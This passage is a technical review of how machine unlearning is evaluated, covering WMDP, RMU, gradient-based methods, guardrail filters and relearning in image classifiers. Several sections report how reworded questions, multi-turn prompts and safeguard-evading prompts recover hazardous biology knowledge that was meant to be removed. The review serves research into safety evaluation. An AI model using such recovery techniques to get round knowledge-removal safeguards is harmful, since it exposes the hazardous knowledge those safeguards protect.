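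By contrast, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on trivia questions with short answers, and only slightly worse on those with two options. The team also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. Unlearning also reduced the model's familiarity with subjects it was not meant to affect, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

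The familiarity score overstated the unlearning method's success because a model needs the books' specific vocabulary to score well, and the method had trained the model to avoid that vocabulary. A model can often answer a trivia question without those words.

Another sign of a weak test is that a model can pass it without unlearning anything. *I'm Not Familiar with the Name Harry Potter* (2024) reports that simple prompting gave results comparable to those of unlearning by fine-tuning. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so if a prompted model and an unlearned model get the same score, the score doesn't show whether the unlearned model's weights still hold the information. Lynch and colleagues did find a difference in the familiarity score, which fell when they told Llama-2 to act as if it didn't know Harry Potter, but fell further with unlearning. Even the larger drop doesn't show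 whether fine-tuning removed the knowledge or only taught the model to avoid it more thoroughly.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured how much the effect of unlearning depends on the form of the question. They tested facts about 200 famous people, presenting each fact as a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and a multiple-choice question, and compared the probability of the correct answer before and after unlearning.

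The first method tested trains a model to answer direct questions with a refusal such as "I don't know". It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. A starting probability of 80% would therefore fall to about 34% on a direct question but only to 76% on a multiple-choice one. The effect of gradient ascent on plain text about the person varied less with question format, but it was also weaker on multiple choice, where it lowered the probability by 20%, compared with 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

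Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter. Unlearning had made "1947" a less likely continuation of a sentence about Stephen King's birth, but it had not made the model less likely to answer "B". The model could still use the fact to pick the right letter. They propose instead editing the weights so that the model treats one concept as another, for example by answering questions about Stephen King as if they were about Donald Trump. They report that this works much better across question forms.

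In both cases, the test that most resembled the unlearning training gave the most favourable result, as the one-rule test did for SCRUB. This is mildly reassuring for WMDP, because multiple choice was the form on which the methods in the Stephen King study looked worst, and the RMU team kept the WMDP questions out of training. A low WMDP score is therefore harder to get by accident than a low familiarity score was, though it still covers only one wording of each question.

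### When rewording doesn't bring the answers back

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested whether WMDP results hold when the biology questions are reworded. They tried a range of rewordings on models from eight unlearning methods. Despite the paper's title, most of the methods were robust to the rewording.

The exception was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). It had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 66.5% to about 30%, but one kind of rewording raised it to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 models had the same weakness. No rewording had a comparable effect on RMU, or on TAR, a method designed to survive later changes to the weights.

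Some methods may have resisted rewording because they damaged the model's general ability. Models treated with TAR, gradient difference and two other methods also scored lower than the original models on a short version of MMLU. A model that has become worse at everything is less likely to answer correctly, however a question is worded. RMU and two other methods resisted rewording while preserving general ability, so they are better evidence that unlearning can withstand this kind of test.

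Jang and colleagues also checked whether the format of models' answers concealed knowledge they still had. They scored each model in two ways. The first used the model's output and counted anything other than a letter from A to D as a guess, worth 25%. The second, which is how WMDP normally works, compared the probabilities of the four letters regardless of the output. If a model retained the answer but refused to give it, the second score should be much higher than the first.

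Across the models the two scores agreed closely, so the malformed answers were not concealing much, although RMU's results at first suggested that they were. Only 40% of RMU's answers had the right format, and about 40% of those were correct, well above chance. Counting the other 60% as guesses gives $0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 31\%$ overall. ELM reached a similar total with 90% of its answers in the right format but few of them correct. One reading is that RMU scrambles the activations on most of the questions and leaves the model able to answer some of the rest.

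A careless test can also understate forgetting. If an unlearned model produces gibberish on a third of the questions, and a new prompt merely gets it to answer with a letter, its score will rise because some of those guesses will be correct by chance. Jang and colleagues suspect that many earlier reports of recovered knowledge showed only that models had gone back to answering in the expected format.

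The probes agreed with the other results. They found no useful information about the answers at any layer of the RMU model, whereas on the Harry Potter model they had done as well as on the original. But a probe can miss knowledge that is still there, since the answers became readable in ELM's activations only after the question was reworded. The RMU result therefore applies only to the wordings the team tried, and it doesn't show whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

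The tester applied each of these rewordings to every question, as in the one-rule membership tests. A determined user could instead look for the wording that works best on the one question that matters. This is hard to test with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed afresh at each of ten wordings would get a question right at least once 94% of the time. A tester who searches for the best wording therefore has to compare the result with that of a model that lacks the knowledge, or check the chosen wording on new questions. The 57.3% for ELM doesn't have this problem, because it comes from one kind of rewording applied to the whole set.

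### What a paper of late 2026 reports

Lynch and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2024 and found that most papers relied on a few improvised tests. Later that year, *MUSE* proposed a benchmark with six criteria for language models. These include whether a model can repeat the text it was meant to forget or answer questions about it, whether a membership test can still detect that text, and how well the model performs after large or repeated deletion requests.

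Testing has since improved in part, judging by *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), though one paper can't represent the whole field. Its method, HGU, looks for statements in a model's output that trusted sources don't support, traces them to particular neurons, and adds gates that turn down about 1% of the neurons in each layer. The paper tests HGU with *MUSE*, reworded questions, conversations over several turns, and prompts meant to get round safeguards. It also tests HGU with further training and compression of the weights, and few papers from 2023 tested their methods so thoroughly.

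However, the part of the main text that covers WMDP still reports only multiple-choice scores, on MMLU questions about physics, law and economics, after the model was supposed to forget those subjects. A model with no knowledge of a subject should score about 25%, whichever letters it favours, provided that the right answers are spread evenly. HGU scored between 14% and 16% on all three subjects, and Zhang and colleagues treat lower scores as better. To score that low, a model has to avoid the right answers, which takes some information about them, unless the scoring counts malformed answers as wrong. Similarly, with the random strings in PaLM 2, too much unlearning made the models easy to recognise again.

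On the standard WMDP questions, which appear in an appendix, HGU averaged 24.4% and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 58.6% to 57.7%. Its closest rival, RapidUn, averaged 25.1%. WMDP accuracy can't rank methods that all score at chance, as these two do, and HGU's score varied by about half a point between runs, so the difference means very little.

The methods still perform differently on tests with altered prompts. The table compares the average WMDP accuracy of four methods with the worst-case recovery of the forgotten material, all in per cent. NPO+KL is a restrained version of gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text, and LUNAR redirects activations.

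| Method | WMDP accuracy | Recovery by rewording | Recovery over several turns | Recovery by safeguard-evading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO+KL | 31.2 | 39.6 | 45.2 | 53.6 |
| LUNAR | 27.1 | 33.7 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| RapidUn | 25.1 | 30.1 | 34.8 | 42.2 |
| HGU | 24.4 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 38.4 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. The one-rule test and U-LiRA also ranked methods for image classifiers in roughly the same order. The tests with altered prompts don't include RMU, the usual point of comparison on WMDP.

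Another test combines two requests in one prompt, one for information the model should have forgotten and one for information it should have kept. The material comes from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. In the largest deletion task, gradient difference scored 0.93 for forgetting and 0.53 for usefulness, but less than 0.01 for treating the two requests separately. HGU scored 0.25 on that last measure, the best of the eleven methods compared. Standard tests use one request per prompt, so they can't detect this failure, although real users often ask for several things at once.

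Zhang and colleagues also put the original activations back into the neurons that HGU had turned down, which restored 62.8% of the forgotten behaviour. Doing the same to an equal number of other neurons in the same layers restored 8.7%. As they argue, this is evidence that HGU picks the right neurons. It also means that most of the machinery for using the knowledge still worked, because HGU freezes all of the original weights and only adds gates to them.

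## Which simple baselines were hard to beat, and is it so for language models?

HGU's lead over other methods, like any new method's, depends partly on how well its developers tuned the others. Every unlearning method has settings to choose, such as the size of each training step and the number of passes. A method can look better just because researchers tuned it carefully and ran the rest on default settings. When researchers gave every unlearning method for image classifiers the same amount of tuning, one of the simplest baselines matched or beat most published methods. For language models the evidence is less complete, and a different baseline performs best.

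### Eighteen methods with equal tuning

When Cadet and colleagues ran their benchmark, most papers compared a new method only with fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random relabelling. The benchmark tested these three baselines alongside seven leading entries from the NeurIPS competition and eight published methods, including gradient difference, SCRUB and SalUn. It used five image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the harder, 100-category CIFAR-100, and a collection of faces labelled by age. The team trained a ResNet-18 on all five datasets and a small vision transformer on four, giving nine combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they applied every method to ten models trained from different random starting weights.

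Each method got three searches of 100 trials to find its best settings. A trial did well if the unlearned model's accuracy was close to the retrained model's, and if a one-rule membership test couldn't tell forgotten images from unseen ones. The team then ranked the methods on much the same two qualities. For accuracy, they added up the relative differences from the retrained model on the retain set, the forget set and the test set:

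$$\text{deviation} = \sum_{s\,\in\,\{\text{retain, forget, test}\}} \left| \frac{\text{accuracy of unlearned model on } s}{\text{accuracy of retrained model on } s} - 1 \right|.$$

A deviation of zero means the accuracies match on all three sets. Because many methods had nearly equal scores, the team sorted them into best, average and worst groups for each combination and counted how often each method was in the best group.

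The fine-tuning baseline was in the best group on accuracy in eight of the nine combinations, tying for first place with Masked-Small-Gradients, a competition entry. Gradient difference was in the best group five times and the average group four times, which put it in the middle of the accuracy ranking, just above the more elaborate SCRUB. Gradient ascent was never in the best group and was in the worst group seven times. The only method that ranked lower never produced a full set of usable models.

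The differences are clearest on CIFAR-100, where even a retrained model gets only 55% of new images right. The table gives the ResNet-18 results. The membership column shows how often the one-rule test was right, and the last column shows how many times faster each method was than retraining.

| Model | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Deviation | Membership test (%) | Speed-up |
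|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 98 | 56 | 0.85 | 73 | – |
| Retrained | 100 | 55 | 55 | 0.00 | 49 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 55 | 54 | 0.05 | 50 | 5.2 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 50 | 53 | 0.15 | 51 | 3.8 |
| SalUn | 98 | 49 | 51 | 0.18 | 49 | 10.7 |
| Gradient difference | 89 | 59 | 49 | 0.29 | 49 | 12.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 33 | 24 | 1.61 | 55 | 40.0 |

Gradient ascent was very fast, but it destroyed most of the model's performance on the retain set and still did worst on the membership test. On CIFAR-10, the 300-trial search found gentler settings that kept 91% accuracy on the retain set. With those settings, however, the membership test was right 54% of the time, barely below the 55% before unlearning, so most traces of the forgotten data remained. Cadet and colleagues recommend replacing gradient ascent with gradient difference as a standard baseline.

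### Why did fine-tuning come last in the competition?

The competition's organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, got almost the opposite result for fine-tuning. It had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods they analysed.

Part of the explanation is that the competition tested each image separately, which is much stricter than measuring average accuracy or applying one rule to all images. Fine-tuning doesn't act on the forget set directly, so traces of particular images could survive even when the average is right. When Cadet and colleagues applied U-LiRA to their best performers on CIFAR-10, they named two competition entries as resistant to it and didn't name fine-tuning.

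But the test can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also failed the easy test in the competition. The fine-tuned model classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 85.6% for the retrained model, whereas on CIFAR-100 the two models' accuracies matched.

The amount of fine-tuning probably matters more. The competition's baseline made one pass over the retain set at a fixed step size. The original training run took 30 passes, so the baseline used about 3% of the computation of retraining. On CIFAR-100, the tuned version took about a fifth as long as retraining, or roughly 35 passes. The competition's time limit would have allowed about six. The organisers tried up to 27 combinations of settings for each of the five published methods they compared, including gradient difference and SCRUB, but they don't list a similar search for fine-tuning. The baseline's last place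 is therefore better evidence about a single pass of fine-tuning than about fine-tuning in general.

The forget sets also differed. Cadet and colleagues deleted images at random, so the deleted images resembled the retained ones, and the retrained model did equally well on deleted and new images. The competition deleted every image of certain people, and the retrained model did much worse on those images than the original model did on the test set, presumably because many people in the test set also appear in the training data. It's hard to know which task is easier for fine-tuning. It would help to run fine-tuning on the competition's faces with tuned settings and several passes over the data, and to score it one image at a time.

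### Damage first, repair afterwards

The two studies' results agree more closely for methods that damage the model and then repair it. The entry with the highest forgetting score in the competition analysis reset 99% of the weights, keeping only the largest, and then trained the model on the retain set. It also lost more accuracy than any other method. Masked-Small-Gradients, which came second in the competition, is more selective. In the image-processing layers, it resets the 30% of weights that a step of gradient difference would change least. It then trains the model on the retain set, changing the other weights in those layers slowly.

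Convolution-Transpose, which is even cruder, swaps the rows and columns of the network's image filters and then trains on the retain set. It came fifth, but the organisers left it out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it. Cadet and colleagues got it to work and found that it was in the best group on the membership test in all nine combinations, held up against U-LiRA on CIFAR-10, and ran on average about ten times faster than retraining.

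It makes sense that this works, because the repair phase uses only the retain set and so can't bring back details that only the forget set could supply. Resetting every weight and then repairing the model would be retraining from scratch, so these methods are a partial version of retraining. They work well for small image networks because a few passes over tens of thousands of images can repair the damage. For a language model, the equivalent repair could require a large part of the original training data.

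The entry that won the competition did less well elsewhere. It pushes the model's predictions on forget images towards an even spread over all categories, then alternates between separating the forget images from the retained ones and repairing the model. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the organisers tried 27 combinations of settings for it and found none that worked well. Random relabelling, a much older method, did well there after light tuning and beat some of the leading entries. In the equal-tuning benchmark, the competition winner ranked slightly above the middle. First place on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another, let alone on a language model.

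### The same baselines on a language model

When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, they tested SCRUB and SSD, two methods from work on image classifiers, on Zephyr-7B. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. In the first version of their paper, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 55.2% and on MMLU from 58.5% to 41.5%, so it harmed general knowledge more than hazardous knowledge. The two methods did so poorly that the team didn't try them on a larger model.

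The fine-tuning baseline also seems much weaker on language models. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, tested this baseline, with an added penalty for large weights, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. A retrained Llama-2-7B gave the answers to be forgotten a length-adjusted probability of 0.15, while the fine-tuned model gave them 0.99. The fine-tuned model also gave the retained answers 0.99, so further training on those answers had almost nothing to correct and probably hardly moved the weights. A longer run with larger steps might do better, as it did on CIFAR-100. But there is little reason to expect that training on more harmless text would make a model forget virology, and Bao and colleagues left this baseline out of their WMDP test.

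That test used Zephyr-7B and included gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), a gentler form of gradient ascent. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the published RMU result added for comparison. The last column is the points lost on biology divided by the points lost on MMLU, so higher is better.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Biology points lost per MMLU point |
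|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7 | 44.5 | 58.5 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8 | 33.0 | 40.8 | 2.1 |
| Gradient difference | 33.7 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| NPO | 45.4 | 40.5 | 49.0 | 2.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 32.5 |

Gradient ascent removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing on the biology questions, but also about half of its advantage on MMLU. Gradient difference and NPO lowered MMLU less, mostly because they also removed less biology knowledge. For all three methods, the loss on MMLU was about the same in proportion to the loss on biology. RMU did far better, though the comparison isn't exact because its figures come from its developers, whose copy of Zephyr-7B started at 63.7% on biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

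Bao and colleagues tested a refinement that limits each method to the most relevant parts of the network. It changed the accuracies by at most about 1.5 points, in most cases for the better. That change is small compared with the gap between all of these methods and RMU, which they didn't include.

### Why gradient ascent breaks the model

The loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, which means the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. According to *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), the model can raise the loss either by making the correct token less likely or by making other tokens more likely, whether or not they make sense.

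The size of the steps makes this worse. Write $z$ for the score that the model gives the correct token before converting scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

In ordinary training, the gradient on $z$ has size $1-p$, so it shrinks towards zero as the model learns. Gradient ascent reverses the gradient's direction but keeps its size, so the gradient grows as the model forgets, from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.999 at $p = 0.001$. The method therefore pushes hardest on tokens that already have very low probability, and these steps also disturb weights that the model needs for other things.

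NPO reduces the push as forgetting proceeds. Its forget loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\text{mean}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to a whole answer, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a setting. With $r = p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$, each step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1, so the two methods take the same step. With $\beta = 0.5$, once an answer has become 100 times less likely, the NPO step is only 0.18 times as large. This slows the damage but doesn't rule it out, and *Unlearners Can Lie* counts NPO among the methods that can badly harm a model's usefulness.

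### Gradient difference can come first or last

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the equal-tuning benchmark for language models. It introduced a shared software library of unlearning methods and tests, and used it to compare eight methods with 27 tuning trials each. Each method had to make Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, forget 10% of TOFU. Because a model learns about TOFU's invented authors only during a short round of fine-tuning, researchers can repeat that round without the forget set and get a retrained model.

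The team scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership tests match those for the retrained model. The team combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. The table shows the overall score with and without privacy for four of the eight methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

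| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranked first of the eight methods when the overall score left out privacy, but last when privacy was included. It had made the forgotten answers so unlikely that a membership test could easily recognise them, much as with the random strings in PaLM 2. The retrained model scored only 0.31 for forgetting, since a model can partly guess some answers about authors it has never read about. Without privacy, its overall score would be about 0.47, lower than that of six of the eight methods, even though it represents perfect forgetting, so that ranking is no use for judging privacy.

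For hazardous knowledge, though, it doesn't matter if the model's ignorance is obvious, so the ranking without privacy is arguably more relevant. That would make tuned gradient difference a strong baseline, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the team tuned each method only for forgetting and usefulness, because developers rarely have a retrained model to tune against, and the ranking without privacy uses those same two criteria. Second, forgetting a few invented authors is easier than forgetting part of biology. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) describes TOFU as closer to undoing the effect of particular training examples, and WMDP as a test of removing a broad capability. Gradient difference has done more damage on WMDP.

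### The same method at three different settings

The damage from gradient difference varies between papers. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 13 points when Bao and colleagues targeted both biology and cybersecurity. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which targeted only cybersecurity, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 26.2%, close to guessing, and its MMLU accuracy by 9.5 points, from 58.1% to 48.6%.

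The third result is much worse. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports baselines run at the default settings of the OpenUnlearning library. After gradient difference was used to remove biology knowledge, the model scored 24.0% on the biology questions, and its MMLU score fell from 57.7% to 26.9%. Gradient ascent gave the same scores to a hundredth of a point. The most likely reason is that both models had collapsed and were choosing the same letter for nearly every question.

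RMU also collapsed in that comparison, to 23.0% on MMLU, although its developers had reported 57.1%. The paper's own method scored 27.3% on biology and 56.5% on MMLU. That is far better than the baselines in the same table but only a modest improvement on RMU's published result, with a lower biology score and a similar loss on MMLU. A reader who saw only that table would greatly overestimate how much the field had advanced.

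Summary scores can understate the difference between methods. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* combines forgetting and MMLU accuracy into one score, which is 0.640 for gradient difference and 0.677 for RMU. It measures forgetting as progress from the original score towards 25%, but it uses raw MMLU accuracy, which includes the 25% that a model would get by guessing. If both parts are measured relative to guessing, the scores become about 0.81 and 0.90, and the gap more than doubles. The paper's best new combination, from 2026, scored 0.674 on the original scale, roughly the same as RMU, which dates from 2024.

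The advice from image classifiers therefore holds in part for language models. Researchers should tune the baselines as carefully as their own method and stop treating plain gradient ascent as the one to beat. For hazardous knowledge, tuned gradient difference is a more informative minimum baseline, and a new method also has to beat a properly working version of RMU. The success of the fine-tuning baseline, the most surprising result for image classifiers, doesn't seem to carry over.

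Newer methods aren't necessarily harder to beat. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 methods to Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, three left the model about as good at predicting the hazardous text as before. Tuning might change this, but beating only these three would be weak evidence that a new method works well.

### Prompts and filters

Some baselines don't change the model. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested two such "guardrails" in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*: an instruction placed before every question, and a filter that checks questions or answers.

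On the Harry Potter test, the instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, a smaller reduction than unlearning achieved. Larger models followed the instruction better. Oddly, the instruction also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing.

On TOFU the instruction had no effect, but a filter that only searched for the names of the forgotten authors blocked 92% to 100% of the questions about them and let through all the others. The filter worked because nearly every TOFU question names its author.

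WMDP is harder to filter because the answer is a single letter, which gives no hint of the subject. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions instead. They had Llama-2-7B judge whether each question involved topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. When the filter flagged a question as too specialised, they told Zephyr-7B to give a random wrong answer. The table compares this filter with a one-line instruction and with RMU, again in per cent. Virology and computer security are parts of MMLU.

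| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |

The filter hid much less hazardous knowledge than RMU, but it did far less harm to neighbouring subjects. RMU lowered the virology score almost to the guessing level and the computer security score by 20 points, while the model's overall MMLU score fell by only one point. Ataee and Triantafillou found the same kind of damage in Llama-3.1-8B using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on hazardous text and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields, but left it unchanged on Wikipedia. If developers want a model that can still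 help virology students, the filter is a serious alternative to RMU.

The filter also did better than SCRUB on everything except the biology questions. It scored 10 points lower than RMU on WMDP's chemistry questions too, but this isn't a fair comparison because the RMU team hadn't tried to remove chemistry knowledge.

A guardrail removes no knowledge from the model because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter and get every answer back, with no further training. Thaker and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to companies that keep the weights private and users who ask ordinary questions without trying to get round the safeguards. They argue that in that setting a filter can protect the information as well as a change to the weights can. They add that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning to be harder to undo than a filter.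 The disagreement is therefore mostly about who has access to the weights and how hard people will try to get the information.

Guardrails are useful baselines even for people who would never rely on one, because a perfect filter would lower WMDP accuracy to 25% and leave MMLU accuracy unchanged without any unlearning. The filter in this experiment fell well short of that, but it used a small model from 2023, and a better model would come closer. *ICCU* (2026) still uses the filter as a baseline, in a harder setting where requests to forget keep accumulating.

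## How do we know that image classifiers keep what they seem to have forgotten?

Unlike a filter, unlearning changes a model's weights, but it may still suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Image classifiers are well suited to testing this because researchers can run the same relearning test on an unlearned model and a retrained one, then compare how much knowledge each recovers.

### How long does relearning take?

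*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses handwritten digits to illustrate the problem. Suppose a network has one output for each digit from 0 to 9, and its developer deletes the output for 9. The network can no longer answer "9", but its earlier layers process pictures of nines exactly as before.

Researchers have proposed measuring the *relearn time*, which is the number of passes over the forget set that an unlearned model needs before its loss on those images falls to a fixed level. If the unlearned model reaches that level much sooner than a model retrained without the images, it has probably kept something that helps it relearn them.

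The team tried this on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces. When the task was to forget a whole category, gradient ascent raised the error on the forget set to 100%, the same as the retrained model's, and random relabelling raised it to about 90%. The models produced by these two methods then relearned the category very quickly. The team's own methods add noise to weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. The resulting models took longer to relearn the category, closer to the retrained model's time, but their error on the retain set rose from zero to about 2% or 3%.

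Relearn time is an awkward measure. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, point out that someone has to choose the target loss, and that models can differ in how fast and how far their loss falls for reasons unrelated to what they remember. The test also trains on the forgotten images, so every model learns them eventually and only the speed is informative. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still builds a method around slowing relearning, partly by repeatedly blending the model's weights with random ones.

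### Information below the final layer

Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on some of the cat and dog pictures in CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer network on the result, and used the mislabelled pictures as the forget set. The wrong labels teach the original model to confuse cats with dogs. If an unlearned model confuses them more often than a retrained model does, it has kept something from the forget set.

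The team then froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last few from scratch on the retain set. Because the retain set contained no mislabelled pictures, any extra confusion after retraining just the final layer had to come from the layers below. A lot of confusion remained, and it decreased gradually as the team retrained more layers. Goel and colleagues concluded that changing only the final layer leaves most of the information about the forget set in the model.

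The usual test, in which the forget set is a whole category, missed this. By that test, a model with a new final layer looked as good as one retrained from scratch. The final layer decides which category name the model gives, and a new one that has never trained on a category doesn't learn to use its name. The layers below may still separate that category's images from the rest, though.

### Training on everything except the forgotten images

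By 2025, researchers had found that language models could regain unlearned knowledge after further training on seemingly unrelated text. This was hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison, and it was unclear exactly which knowledge should have been removed. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied the problem in image classifiers.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data, then had it unlearn the 500 most atypical pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that category. A model usually misclassifies such pictures unless it has trained on them. The unlearning methods included SCRUB, gradient difference, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers comes from work on language models and resembles RMU. It pushes the model's activations on the data to be forgotten away from their original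 direction and keeps its activations on other data close to what they were.

After 100 passes of unlearning, several of the models classified about half of the forgotten aeroplanes correctly. The retrained model classified slightly under half correctly, so the unlearning methods used on those models seemed to have worked.

The team then trained each model for ten more passes on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten images. The retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes hardly changed, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% for the models unlearned with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling.

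This is much stronger evidence than a short relearn time, because the retain set could not have supplied the missing information. The retrained model had learned from the same images and still got more than half of the forgotten aeroplanes wrong, so the information must have been in the weights of the unlearned models.

The team repeated the test with 10 or 100 of the forgotten images added to the retain set, and measured accuracy on the other forgotten images. The retrained model improved slightly. In another version, the 500 atypical images came from all ten categories, and the retrained model didn't improve even with the added images, presumably because learning an atypical picture of a frog doesn't help with an atypical picture of a lorry. Many of the unlearned models still reached nearly 100% accuracy.

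A one-rule membership test detected little of this. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 55.0% for Circuit Breakers, compared with 52.2% for the retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a stronger membership test might have found the problem.

The researchers ran each experiment only once. A jump from 50% to nearly 100% on hundreds of images is too large to be chance, but the exact ranking of the methods is less certain. The main result also held for a larger network, ResNet-34, and for CIFAR-100. The effect was smaller on Imagenette, a dataset of larger photographs, because SCRUB had not forgotten much there and so had less to recover. Its accuracy on the forget set rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%.

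### Why ordinary images hide the effect

The effect disappeared when the team used the most typical aeroplanes instead. A retrained model classifies nearly all of them correctly without having trained on them, so there is no gap between its accuracy and the accuracy an unlearned model might recover.

A random sample has the same problem because most of its images are typical. Suppose 20 of 500 images are atypical. A retrained model might classify all the typical images and half of the atypical ones correctly, and score 98%. A model that has recovered everything would score 100%. The two-point gap looks harmless, even though the second model correctly classifies every image that a model could only get right by training on it.

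The equal-tuning benchmark by Cadet and colleagues used random forget sets, so its CIFAR-10 results could easily have missed this kind of failure. The failure matters for privacy because atypical images make the most difference when they are included in the training data. Maheri and colleagues likewise found that the most memorised images were the easiest to identify after unlearning.

Siddiqui and colleagues also provide some evidence about the fine-tuning baseline, which did well in that benchmark. Fine-tuning on the retain set unlearned the atypical images only when combined with *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The table shows percentage accuracy after different amounts of fine-tuning with weight decay. The third column shows accuracy after ten more passes on the same retain set without weight decay.

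| Passes of unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after further training | Test accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 92.5 |
| 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 90.3 |
| 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 88.2 |

After 50 passes, the model's accuracy seemed to be approaching the retrained model's, but it then recovered the ability to recognise most of the forgotten aeroplanes. Even after 100 passes, accuracy recovered to 66%, well above the retrained model's. Training on the same images made the model lose this ability when its weights were shrinking and regain it when they weren't. The first row also fits the poor result of a single pass in the NeurIPS competition.

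### Do the images have to be familiar?

Someone who obtains a model's weights may not have its training data. To test how much this matters, the team took a model unlearned with SCRUB and replaced the retain set with CIFAR-10's test images, which the model had never trained on. Accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes still rose, but somewhat less than with the retain set. The difference shrank as the team added more of the forgotten images to the training.

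Training on familiar images therefore seems to restore more of what the model had forgotten than training on new ones. This may be because the original model fitted the retain set and the forget set together, so training on the retain set pulls the weights back towards a state that suits both. New images would pull less directly towards that state. However, the test set is only about a fifth as large as the retain set, which might account for some of the difference.

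Siddiqui and colleagues relate the result to earlier work on models that process documents in a fixed, repeating order. Such a model begins to recover a document shortly before processing it again, so the neighbouring documents seem to act as reminders.

### How far have the weights moved?

If further training pulls the weights back towards the original model, it should matter how far unlearning moved them. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this in two ways. The simpler one is the distance between the two sets of weights,

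$$d = \lVert \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert_2,$$

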